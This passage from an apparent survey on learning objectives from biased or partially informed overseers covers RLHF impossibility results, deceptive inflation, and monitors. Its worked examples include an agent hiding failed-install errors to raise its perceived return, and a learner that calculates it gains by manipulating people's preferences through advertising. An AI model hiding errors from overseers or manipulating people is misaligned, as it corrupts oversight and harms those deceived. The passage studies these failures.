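In the running example, both α and γ are 10%. If labels lean towards the better answer in both worlds, 230 disputed judgments, from about 2,300 prompts, are enough to reduce the expected loss to 0.1%. If both overseers pick the hedged answer on 40% of disputed prompts, the loss in the worse world is at least 5% even after a billion judgments. The oracle doesn't help, because it can only direct the learner to the disputed prompts, where the labels split 60/40 in either world. The original running example is the extreme case, ε = ½, in which both overseers always pick the confident answer.

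When labels favor the worse answer more often than not in both worlds, the flip rate is above one half, and a learner that knows this can still reverse the majority vote. Even a careful overseer can produce such labels. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) gives an example in which one policy has the higher average reward, but an overseer who compares single runs tends to prefer the other. This can happen when the better policy's high average comes from rare, large successes. More comparisons then make a majority vote more likely to pick the wrong policy.

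A learner that doesn't know which way the labels are biased has to consider all of these overseers, including the two that produce identical labels. Gaikwad's upper bound therefore assumes that the overseer is right more often than not on the biased prompts. The misled overseer in the running example violates this assumption, which is called the Massart condition.

Gaikwad posted three versions of the paper between 4 and 15 September 2025. In the third version's abstract, Gaikwad still claims that learning takes exponentially many samples, so the revisions have not settled the matter. The paper has no experimental results that could settle it either, only a protocol that lists what to measure.

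### Finding the biased prompts without an oracle

Gaikwad suggests several ways to build a flagger. One is to train a preference model and look for prompts where it predicts the overseer's judgments badly. Another is to train two models on different views of the data and look for prompts where their predictions differ.

These methods could work when the evidence is weak. If the overseer's judgments split 60/40 on disputed prompts and are consistent elsewhere, the prediction errors will be concentrated on the disputed prompts. But in the original running example, "prefer the confident answer" predicts every judgment correctly, so no prompt stands out. Two models trained on that overseer's judgments may learn the same rule and agree everywhere. The methods find places where the overseer is inconsistent, which need not be where the overseer is wrong. Gaikwad would estimate the bias from comparisons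 that someone has checked separately. That could reveal a consistent error, because the checks add information from outside the overseer's feedback.

Training can also change how much the biased prompts matter. Gaikwad models a process that gives more weight to prompts with a high score under the learned reward model, so the share of biased prompts grows if they tend to score higher. Suppose the disputed 10% of prompts score one point above the rest, and the process weights each prompt by the exponential of its score. Their share then rises to about 23%. The extra disputed prompts provide more evidence about the objective when evidence is weak, but if both worlds produce the same labels, they provide none and raise the error floor from 5% to almost 12%.

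### Which side other lower bounds fall on

One should therefore ask whether the alternative objective would change the distribution of the labels at all before asking how many labels a learner needs. The answer differs among other recent lower bounds for preference feedback, and it isn't always obvious from their formulas.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, derives results of both kinds from one model of an overseer with limited attention. The log-odds that the overseer prefers one answer to another are

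default + attention × difference in reward,

where the default covers influences such as order, format and salience. Suppose the default is zero, and the learner knows the overseer's attention and how far apart the answers are, but not which is better. If attention times the difference is 0.405, the overseer picks the better answer 60% of the time, and the KL per label is again 0.081. To identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error, any learner then needs at least 20 labels. With a tenth of the attention, the minimum rises to about 2,000. This is weak evidence, and more labels make up for it unless attention is exactly zero.

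The result changes when the learner doesn't know the default. Suppose the overseer picks the confident answer over the hedged one 60% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.405 in its favour. The overseer may value confidence, with a reward difference of 0.405, an attention of 1 and no default. Or the hedged answer may be better by 1, with an attention of only 0.2 and a default of 0.605 towards the confident one. Both explanations give the same 60%. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any reward function can produce any comparison probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so corrupted feedback can exactly imitate genuine preference.

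Even without defaults, the size of a difference is hard to infer when we don't know how attentive the overseer was. An even split might mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way the overseer didn't notice. Response times may help distinguish these cases. Xing analysed data from 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Response times carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for the choices.

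*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) proves an error floor that doesn't depend on dataset size, but the floor comes from weak evidence rather than exact imitation. In the simplest version, the overseer has one of M equally likely targets in mind, and the feedback carries limited information about it. With a thousand targets and 2 nats of information (units based on natural logs), any learner picks the wrong target at least 61% of the time. However, the overseer has a new target for each decision, and the learner gets only one feedback signal about it. Ten signals about the same target could carry up to 20 nats, and the floor would disappear. The result therefore doesn't rule out learning a fixed objective from many judgments.

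*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a clearer example of weak evidence. Its lower bound for a finite budget depends on label noise relative to the variation in true rewards.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) is harder to classify as weak evidence or exact imitation. It considers n items and preferences that deviate by at most m from the best-fitting model, and states that learning takes on the order of n²/m² comparisons. This number grows as the misspecification shrinks, which is strange if misspecification is what makes learning harder. It would make more sense as the number needed to measure deviations of size m on every pair, which would be a weak-evidence result. But the paper's lower bound also allows adversarial noise to determine a share m of each preference probability. With m = 0.1, an answer that is better by 0.22 units of reward can then produce the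 same labels as one that is worse by 0.22, and no number of comparisons would separate them.

Some errors persist with unlimited data only because the learner fits the wrong kind of model. In an example from Xing, the overseer prefers A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. A is the best item and wins both of its comparisons. But the standard reward model, Bradley–Terry, gives each item a single score, and B's large margin over C pushes B's score above A's. More data doesn't correct this, but a majority vote on each pair would.

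Real votes show a mild version of the problem. Xing analyzed 15,001 votes comparing 32 chatbots on the Chatbot Arena website and found more inconsistency than sampling noise would explain if each chatbot had a single score. The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and may come from pooling different voters and prompts rather than from limited attention.

*MiCRo* (2025) proves a similar limit for populations made up of groups with different preferences. A single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error on such populations, however flexible its reward function. *MiCRo* proposes a mixture of models instead.

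A mixture can't always solve the problem, because different populations can produce the same comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, take the intended objective to be the average reward across annotators. They prove that even with only two annotators and unlimited data, any learner's estimate can be arbitrarily far from that average. Suppose people choose answer X over answer Y a third of the time. Both annotators might prefer Y by 0.69 units of reward. Alternatively, one might prefer X by 0.69, and so choose it two thirds of the time, while the other prefers Y so strongly that they practically never choose X. Together, these two also choose X a third of the time. The average preference for Y is 0.69 in the first population but has no upper limit in the second.

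With three annotators, the option with the lower average reward can even win most comparisons. If two annotators choose X 80% of the time and the third chooses it 1% of the time, X wins about 54% of comparisons, although the average reward is 0.61 higher for Y. Three annotators who all slightly prefer X would produce the same 54%. Nobody has made a mistake in either population, so better annotators wouldn't help. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier work recovered such mixtures when there were enough alternatives to compare.

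The format of the feedback matters for a single person too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards by watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the person's regret grows more slowly than time, the behaviour reveals the preferred action in each state but not, in general, how the other actions compare, so many reward functions fit equally well. The paper gives guarantees for the full reward function under stronger assumptions, such as that the person chooses better actions more often, in a known proportion to their value.

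A single bound can also contain both kinds of limit. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, consider M sources of feedback over K rounds. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the intended ones by a total of at most ω. Regret is then at least of order

max(√(K/M), ω).

The √(K/M) term comes from weak evidence, and more sources reduce it. With K = 10,000 and constants ignored, it falls from 100 with one source to 10 with a hundred. The ω term stays the same however many sources there are, because they can all deviate in the same direction. A learner that pools all the labels as if they were unbiased can do worse, with regret of order ω√K.

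Suppose a confident tone sways all hundred sources and lowers the probability of picking the hedged answer from 60% to 40% on disputed prompts, which are a tenth of all prompts. With this deviation of 0.2, ω reaches about 200 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing in proportion to K.

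## Overseers who see only part of what happened

Extra sources of feedback don't help when they all err in the same direction, and missing information can cause this. If a log omits an error message, everyone who reads it is likely to misjudge what happened in the same way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what a learner can infer from an overseer who compares behaviours honestly and sensibly, but sees only part of each one and has to guess the rest.

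### From observations to judgments

An agent's *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through, and its *return* G is the total reward the intended objective assigns to those states. The overseer receives an observation of the trajectory, and different trajectories can produce the same observation. Lang and colleagues assume that the overseer judges as follows.

1. After each observation, the overseer assigns a probability to every trajectory that could have produced it.
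2. The overseer averages the returns of those trajectories, weighted by these probabilities. This average is the *perceived return*.
3. Given two observations, the overseer chooses between them with log-odds proportional to the difference in perceived return.

The probabilities from step 1 form the *belief matrix* B, which has a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of returns, G, gives the list of perceived returns, B·G.

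In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed the driver for a graphics card and may now install CUDA, software that lets programs compute on the card. It can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that suppresses error messages, or stop. The driver is worth 1, a working copy of CUDA adds 10, a failed installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. The overseer sees only the log. When the log shows only the driver, the overseer thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure.

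| What happened after the driver | What the log shows | True return | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed, errors suppressed or not | Driver and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Driver installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Driver installed | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped | Driver installed | 1 | −2 |

The short log has a perceived return of −2, the average of −5 and 1, so the overseer ranks a hidden failure above one that the agent reported. This remains true until the overseer assigns a probability of five sixths to a hidden failure, which lowers the short log's perceived return to −4, the same as the reported failure's.

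### Policies that look better than they are

Standard preference training assumes that the overseer is judging the trajectories themselves. Lang and colleagues prove that when a given trajectory always produces the same observation, training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average perceived return. The same holds for direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

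The table compares the agent's options in two settings. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time, and the overseer is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

| Policy | True, 50% success | Perceived, 50% suspicion | True, 10% success | Perceived, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA, show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
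| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |

In the first setting, training selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, when the overseer overestimates its trajectories by more on average and its perceived return is higher. Here the average overestimate rises from zero to 1.5, and the true return falls by 0.5.

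In the second setting, the agent should stop, but training selects a policy that attempts an installation that will probably fail. The policy looks good because the overseer can tell from its log that the agent isn't hiding anything. This is *overjustification*, in which the overseer underestimates the policy's trajectories by less on average than if the agent had stopped, but the true return is lower. Here the average underestimate falls from 5.4 to zero, and the true return falls by 3.5.

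Theorem 4.5 of the paper applies when observations are deterministic, the trained policy isn't truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest perceived return. Under these conditions, the trained policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to that optimal policy.

1. A policy's perceived return equals its true return, plus its average overestimate, minus its average underestimate.
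2. The trained policy has the higher perceived return and the lower true return, so its overestimate minus its underestimate must be larger.
3. Either its overestimate is larger, which together with the higher perceived return is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which together with the lower true return is overjustification.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how much harm they do. It also doesn't require the agent to have any intention. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and an agent can meet that definition without ever representing an overseer.

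Making the overseer more suspicious solves only part of the problem. In the first setting, training selects the policy that shows errors if the overseer's suspicion exceeds five sixths. But when the chance of success is below one third, the best policy is to stop, and training never selects it, however suspicious the overseer is. If the installation fails, an agent that hides errors produces the same log as one that stops, and if it succeeds, the agent that hides errors produces a better log, so hiding always looks better to the overseer than stopping.

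The problem would disappear if the overseer knew the agent's policy exactly and updated as an ideal Bayesian. An overseer who knew that the agent always hides errors would be certain that a short log meant failure, and would correctly estimate the policy's return as 3.0. It is unrealistic to expect an overseer to know this much, particularly since training keeps changing the policy.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result in terms of evaluation error, which is perceived return minus true return. If an inferior policy looks optimal, its evaluation error must exceed the truly optimal policy's by at least the gap between their true returns. In the first setting, the errors differ by 1.5 and the true returns by 0.5.

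Li and colleagues propose using penalties to cancel a deceptive policy's excess evaluation error. A second model, the monitor, reads the full trajectory and describes any deception it finds. A fixed verifier then checks the description and penalises the agent if the description is correct. They prove that with a perfect verifier, no deceptive policy survives in equilibrium if its expected penalty exceeds its excess evaluation error. In the first setting, failures occur half the time, so a penalty above 3 for each hidden failure is enough. The guarantee still holds with moderate verifier errors if the penalties remain large enough. In experiments with language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, they report that the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26% more than the strongest alternative.

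The guarantee covers deception but not overjustification. In the second setting, the agent that attempts the installation and shows its errors deceives nobody, so it receives no penalty and still looks better to the overseer than one that stops. The monitor also has to read everything the overseer missed, so the method doesn't show how to learn without that information.

### What remains ambiguous when the beliefs are known

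A learner could instead use the overseer's beliefs to interpret the judgments. Suppose it knows the belief matrix exactly and has unlimited comparisons, which reveal every perceived return up to a shared constant. Theorem 5.2 states that another return function G̃ would give identical feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions:

- B·G′ = 0, so the overseer's beliefs average G′ to zero after every observation;
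- some assignment of rewards to individual states produces G′.

The constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the *ambiguity*. If this set contains only zero, the feedback identifies the return function up to a constant. Otherwise, the feedback can't distinguish G from G + G′ for any nonzero G′ in the set.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. An alternative objective could score each trajectory by how its log looks to the original overseer, so that a hidden failure and a decision to stop are both worth −2. An overseer with this objective would average −2 and −2 to get −2, and give exactly the same feedback as the original overseer. Some assignment of rewards to states produces these returns if the overseer is equally suspicious of a completely empty log, as Lang and colleagues assume. "Produce a good-looking log" is therefore a coherent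 alternative to the intended objective, and the best policy under it is to hide errors.

Successful installations add a second ambiguity, which doesn't depend on the assumption about empty logs. The log is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the overseer considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback determines only that their returns average 11. An overseer who valued success at 1 without suppression and 21 with it would give the same judgments. Lang and colleagues point out that the value with suppression can be arbitrarily large, which would give the agent a reason to suppress errors even though the learner had modelled the overseer's beliefs correctly.

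The ambiguity disappears in another of the paper's examples. An agent has installed the programming language Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors from the second installation, so a silent success looks the same as stopping. When the log shows no error, the overseer gives the silent success a probability of 10%. If we set the return of doing nothing to zero, a learner can reason as follows.

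1. An agent that tries to install NumPy before Python gets an error, and its log has a perceived return of −1. Only one trajectory produces this log, so an error costs 1 compared with doing nothing.
2. Installing Python and then failing to install NumPy has a perceived return of 0, again with no uncertainty about what happened. Without the error it would have been 1, so installing Python and stopping is worth 1.
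3. The ambiguous log has a perceived return of 1.5. This is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 times the value of a silent success, which must therefore be 6.

Here "produce a good-looking log" is no longer a coherent alternative, because it would make stopping after Python worth 1.5, whereas the other comparisons fix that value at 1. The same check doesn't work in the CUDA example, because an agent that does nothing also leaves a log that might hide a failure, and the learner has no unambiguous trajectory to compare it with.

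The last step of this calculation depends on the 10%. If the learner had assumed 20%, it would have valued a silent success at 3.5 and chosen a different policy. The agent can also install NumPy with a long, detailed log, which proves success but lowers the payoff by 1 because the overseer dislikes reading it. With a 50% chance of success, the default installation is worth 3.0 and the detailed one 2.5. A learner that assumed 20% would value the default at 1.75 and choose the detailed log, which is overjustification. Any assumed probability above 12.5% leads to the same mistake.

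Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a sufficiently small error in the belief matrix causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality depends on the overseer's beliefs. If the learner assumes the overseer gives a silent success a probability of 11% when the actual figure is 10%, the inferred value of that success is off by about 0.45. If the learner assumes 91% when the actual figure is 90%, the error is about 0.05. The learner therefore needs to know an overseer's beliefs most accurately where the overseer gives a low probability to what actually happened.

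Lang and colleagues also tested a belief-aware learner on simulated overseers in two settings for each example. Standard training found a suboptimal policy in all four, while the belief-aware learner found the optimal one in three. In the fourth, the CUDA setting with a 50% chance of success, it still hid errors. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory implies that ambiguity remains there too. The experiment is a best case, since the learner received the exact belief matrix and exact choice probabilities. They also construct an example in which some objectives that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard training does.

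### Features in place of trajectories

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events in a long log. They suggest it would be more realistic to model an overseer's expectations about the features that matter for reward.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Their belief model specifies which features each trajectory has and which features the overseer believes it has after each observation. The overseer assigns a value to every feature. The true return is the sum of these values over the real features, and the perceived return is the sum over the believed features. Knowing the model removes the ambiguity if every change in the values that preserves all perceived returns also preserves all true returns.

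The running example fails this test. Suppose the features are accuracy and confidence, and the overseer believes that the more confident answer is always the accurate one. If the overseer perceives that answer as better by 2 on every prompt, the values of accuracy and confidence must add up to 2. They could be 2 for accuracy and 0 for confidence, as in world A, or the reverse, as in world B. The learner can't tell which world it is in, even when it is given the overseer's exact beliefs.

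The learner could tell the two worlds apart if the record also included pairs of equally confident answers where the overseer knows which one is right. The overseer would perceive the right answer as better by 2 in world A and by 0 in world B. In world A, the learner could then infer that the overseer values only accuracy, and it could correct the judgments on the disputed prompts. The same reasoning applies to one of Lang and Forré's cases, in which the overseer fails to detect a vulnerability in code. If the overseer notices vulnerabilities in simpler programs, the learner can infer from those judgments how much a vulnerability matters to the overseer.

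An exact belief model is a demanding requirement, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker one called *covering*. One model covers another if, for every objective the second can express, the first can express an objective with the same true returns and the same perceived returns. They prove that a covering model is enough to recover the correct returns, provided it leaves no ambiguity. This holds because the covering model can express the correct objective, which fits the feedback, and without ambiguity every other objective that fits must give the same returns.

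A model with more detailed features can cover a simpler one. Suppose the overseer thinks only about accuracy, while the learner's model counts correct names and correct numbers separately. If accuracy is the sum of the two counts, the learner can assign the same value to each correct name and each correct number. Accuracy must equal that sum both in what the answer contains and in what the overseer believes it contains, so a detailed and correct description of the answers isn't enough.

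More features also create more ways for objectives to differ without affecting the feedback. In the running example, if accuracy were the model's only feature, the feedback would immediately imply that accuracy is worth 2, which is correct in world A but wrong in world B. Adding confidence as a feature lets the model cover both overseers, but the feedback is then ambiguous until the extra comparisons are added. The model must be broad enough to include the real overseer but restricted enough for the data to determine the values.

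Knowing what the overseer treats as equivalent can supply some of that restriction. Lang and Forré study an overseer whose concepts don't distinguish between situations related by a symmetry of the environment, so the learner can assume that the reward function is symmetric. In the CUDA example, a similar assumption would be that the overseer doesn't care how the agent got the installation to succeed. Both kinds of success would then be worth 11, which would remove that part of the ambiguity.

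### Where the belief model comes from

Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to supply both the features and the overseer's beliefs about them. The model's internal representation of a full trajectory would provide the real features. A version adapted to imitate the overseer, and shown only what the overseer sees, would provide the features the overseer believes the trajectory has. They haven't tested the proposal, which requires the network to represent both the facts and the overseer's mistakes in a form that meets the covering condition. Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks, which is one reason they chose a monitor.

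A complete model would also have to cover overseers' beliefs about more than the behaviour they are shown. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), an overseer prefers the start of a risky path because they wrongly expect the trained agent to act optimally from there on. This preference can lead to a worse policy, even though the overseer saw everything that happened. A human study in the same paper found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affect their preferences. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes another source of error: an inaccurate model of how the environment changes leads to wrong beliefs about its hidden state, which distort the learned reward.

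Feedback can rule out some belief models but may not distinguish between the rest, even with the extra comparisons. In the table, one overseer takes a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, and the other takes hedging as one.

| | Takes confidence as a sign of accuracy | Takes hedging as a sign of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Value of accuracy | 2 | 2 |
| Value of confidence | 0 | 4 |
| Perceived advantage of the confident answer over the hedged one | 2 + 0 = 2 | −2 + 4 = 2 |
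| Perceived advantage of the right answer when both are equally confident | 2 | 2 |
| Truly better answer on disputed prompts | Hedged, by 2 | Confident, by 2 |

Both overseers give the same feedback on every comparison, but they want opposite answers on the disputed prompts. A learner that knows how the overseer interprets tone can work out which answer the overseer wants. If it assumes the wrong model of the overseer's beliefs, it becomes certain of the wrong answer, because that model also fits all the data and allows only one answer.

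If any belief model is allowed, every record of judgments is compatible with every objective, just as when any corruption is allowed. A single feature called "overall goodness" is enough to produce this result, because its actual values can match any objective while the values the overseer believes it has match the judgments. The positive results of Lang and colleagues and of Lang and Forré therefore depend on information about the overseer's beliefs from a source other than the comparisons. Without it, the learner faces the general problem of an unknown planner, in which both the overseer's values and how they lead to judgments are unknown.

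## Why an overseer's errors cannot be separated from the overseer's values

False beliefs are only one reason why people's judgments depart from what they want. People also misjudge probabilities, give in to impulses and copy earlier judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent all of these as a single function from values to behaviour, and ask what a learner can infer without knowing that function. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to infer a person's goals from the person's actions. The argument applies equally to feedback, because giving a judgment is also an action.

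### Planners and rewards

A *planner* p is a rule that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, p(R). It contains everything about how a person pursues what they want, including their skills, false beliefs, bad habits and lapses of attention. The learner observes only the resulting policy π. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with that policy if p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. Further observation would therefore teach it nothing. They prove (Theorem 1) that even then, every reward function R is compatible with π under some planner, where a planner maps reward functions to policies. The proof uses the planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π for every R.

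The paper calls this proof trivial. Knowing p(R) is like knowing the sum of two numbers, where the first can be anything as long as the second makes up the difference. The second half of the theorem states that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward, and it rules out few planners.

A learner that reasons with probabilities has the same difficulty. To judge how well a reward R explains the behaviour, it has to compute

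P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The last factor is the learner's prior probability for each planner, and without it the formula has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case.

Theorists already knew that behaviour leaves rewards partly undetermined. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. A rational person may also act the same way under two quite different rewards, but a learner can often tell these apart by watching the person in other environments. This method fails when the planner is unknown, because the planner may respond to each new environment in any way at all. Everitt and colleagues' theorem then applies, so whatever policy the learner adopts, some compatible reward gives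 that policy at least half the worst possible regret.

### The degenerate pairs

When this is applied to feedback, a state is a prompt with its two answers, and the action is the overseer's pick. In the running example, if the confident answer is also the more accurate one on the undisputed prompts, the overseer's whole policy is "pick the confident answer".

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

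- The *indifferent* planner returns π for every reward, and its reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to any other. This person wants exactly what they do.
- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is −R_π. This person wants the opposite of everything they do and fails every time.

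The last pair is an example of a general construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that produces the behaviour p would produce for the opposite reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, (−p, −R) does too.

The table shows these pairs for the running example, along with the pair from world A and its negative.

| Planner | Reward | Better answer on the undisputed 90% | Better answer on the disputed 10% |
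|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by a confident tone (world A) | Accuracy | More confident | Hedged |
| Greedy (world B) | Confidence | More confident | Confident |
| Indifferent | Zero | Neither | Neither |
| Anti-greedy | Minus confidence | Less confident | Hedged |
| World A's planner, negated | Minus accuracy | Less confident | Confident |

All five produce the same record, yet they support every possible combination of better answers. World B is the greedy pair. Since the overseer always picks the confident answer, a reward for whatever the overseer picks is the same as a reward for confidence. Standard preference training also arrives at this pair, because it treats the picks as evidence of what the overseer wants.

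A designer also can't use the degenerate pairs to work out which of the overseer's judgments to distrust, because the greedy pair implies that none of them are mistakes and the anti-greedy pair implies that all of them are.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Most of these pairs look absurd, so a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, which is how learning theorists usually escape impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A learner that follows this version of Occam's razor halves a pair's prior weight for every additional bit of complexity.

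They show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest of all compatible pairs.

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy π. The instruction "apply p to R" turns a program for the pair into a program for π.
2. Another short instruction turns the program for π into the indifferent planner, which returns π for every input. Attaching a reward of zero costs almost nothing.
3. Alternatively, "give 1 if the action is the one π takes, and 0 otherwise" turns the program for π into R_π. The greedy planner needs only a search for the highest reward, and two minus signs then give the anti-greedy pair.
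4. Suppose each complete conversion adds at most c bits. All three degenerate pairs are then within c bits of the simplest pair.

The same reasoning applies to negation. The shortest description of (−p, −R) is at most c bits longer than that of (p, R), and because negating twice restores the original, the reverse also holds. With c = 10, one pair can be at most about a thousand times as probable as the other under the prior, and which one is more probable depends on the programming language. Both pairs predict every judgment perfectly, so no number of further judgments can change that ratio.

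In the running example, simplicity probably favors world B even if the overseer wants accuracy. A description of world B needs only the rule "prefer the confident answer", which accounts for the whole record, while a description of world A has to specify both what makes an answer accurate and how a confident tone overrides accuracy.

### What is proved and what is argued

Both simplicity results are theorems about languages in which the conversions take at most c bits, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *c-reasonable*. It seems safe to assume that ordinary programming languages meet this condition for a small c, though this is a judgment. In most of them, for example, the greedy planner is a short loop that remembers the best action so far. But one can invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the pair that people would endorse, and every other pair takes an enormous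 program. The theorems are of no use for such a language, but designing it would require already knowing the right pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture (Conjecture 9) that the pair people would endorse is *not* among the simplest. They have no proof, and they explain that a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably solve the whole problem. Their argument has three parts.

Real biases are highly detailed. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner must reproduce that difference, as well as the size of every other bias in every situation.

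When people call a choice irrational, they draw on information that the person's policy does not contain. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Someone who separates another person's values from that person's errors therefore also reveals their own culture and history.

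Finally, they point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating errors from values and have not found one. This is the weakest of the three arguments, and they seem to recognise that, since they call it indicative but not a proof.

The impossibility holds whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the endorsed pair and the degenerate pairs are all among the simplest, so simplicity doesn't select the endorsed one. If it is true, simplicity counts against the endorsed pair. An endorsed pair that takes a thousand more bits to describe than a degenerate one starts with odds of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against it.

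Other measures of simplicity don't readily exclude the greedy and indifferent pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that also counting running time doesn't exclude the greedy pair, provided the planner can read the reward function's source code. The greedy pair is normally slow because it checks every action against the policy, but with this access the planner can detect the special form of R_π and run the policy only once. The indifferent pair is about as fast as the policy itself, even without this access. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a minimal planner.

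One could also require planner and reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three. But a simple rule can divide situations into two groups, using the indifferent pair for one and the greedy pair for the other. This hybrid can split the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion. Rohin Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. He still thinks it suggests that those methods would be insufficient too.

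### Asking the overseer about mistakes

Asking the overseer which judgments were mistakes doesn't distinguish world A from world B. If a designer returns to a disputed prompt and asks whether picking the confident answer was an error, the overseer in world A says no because they still believe that answer, and the overseer in world B also says no.

A reply of "yes" would be more encouraging, but it also has two explanations. The overseer may value accuracy and have noticed the mistake, or they may value confidence and be giving the reply they think a careful rater ought to give. Formally, the question is another state and the reply is another action, produced by the same planner that turns the overseer's values into judgments. Theorem 1 applies to this extended policy too.

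Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a similar regress in economics. A person chooses x over y today but would have chosen y over x if asked yesterday. Letting the person decide which choice should count can't give a neutral verdict, because they would have to decide yesterday or earlier, at the same distance from the outcome as one of the disputed choices. Asking which decision should have authority over the others produces another choice, and the regress has "no logical stopping point".

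People's replies can still be useful if we are willing to trust them. In an experiment reported in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people an incentive to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries and had a chance to reconsider any choices that broke their own rules. Many revised the choices to fit the rules. Calling the original choices mistakes, as Nielsen and Rehbeck do, gives the rule and the reconsidered choice more authority than the first choice. Armstrong and Mindermann are warier of such self-assessments, because even the order of the questions can change what people report about their own values.

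Looking inside the overseer doesn't necessarily separate its errors from its values either. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. Even though we know its complete algorithm, it could want to press the first button and the switch interferes, it could always have wanted to press the second and the switch frees it to do so, or the switch could change what it wants.

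The choice between such readings matters once a learner can influence the overseer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that infers people like a product after a manipulative advertisement gets them to buy it. On one reading, the advertisement changed what people want; on another, it made them act against what they want. Suppose a learner gives the first reading a probability of only 1%. Left alone, people obtain 0.200 units of reward per step. Manipulation would lower this to 0.195 by their original values but yield 1 by the new ones. The expected reward from manipulating them is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.195, or about 0.203, which is more than 0.200, so the learner manipulates them.

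Internal details are more helpful when we know what they represent. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, and she stays in while her opponent Bob bets confidently. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to charm him. We could tell which from her algorithm. If it computes her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and stays in when it looks low, she wants him to win. This inference works only if the part of the algorithm we label "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and a human brain doesn't come with labels that identify its parts.

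### People attribute errors to one another

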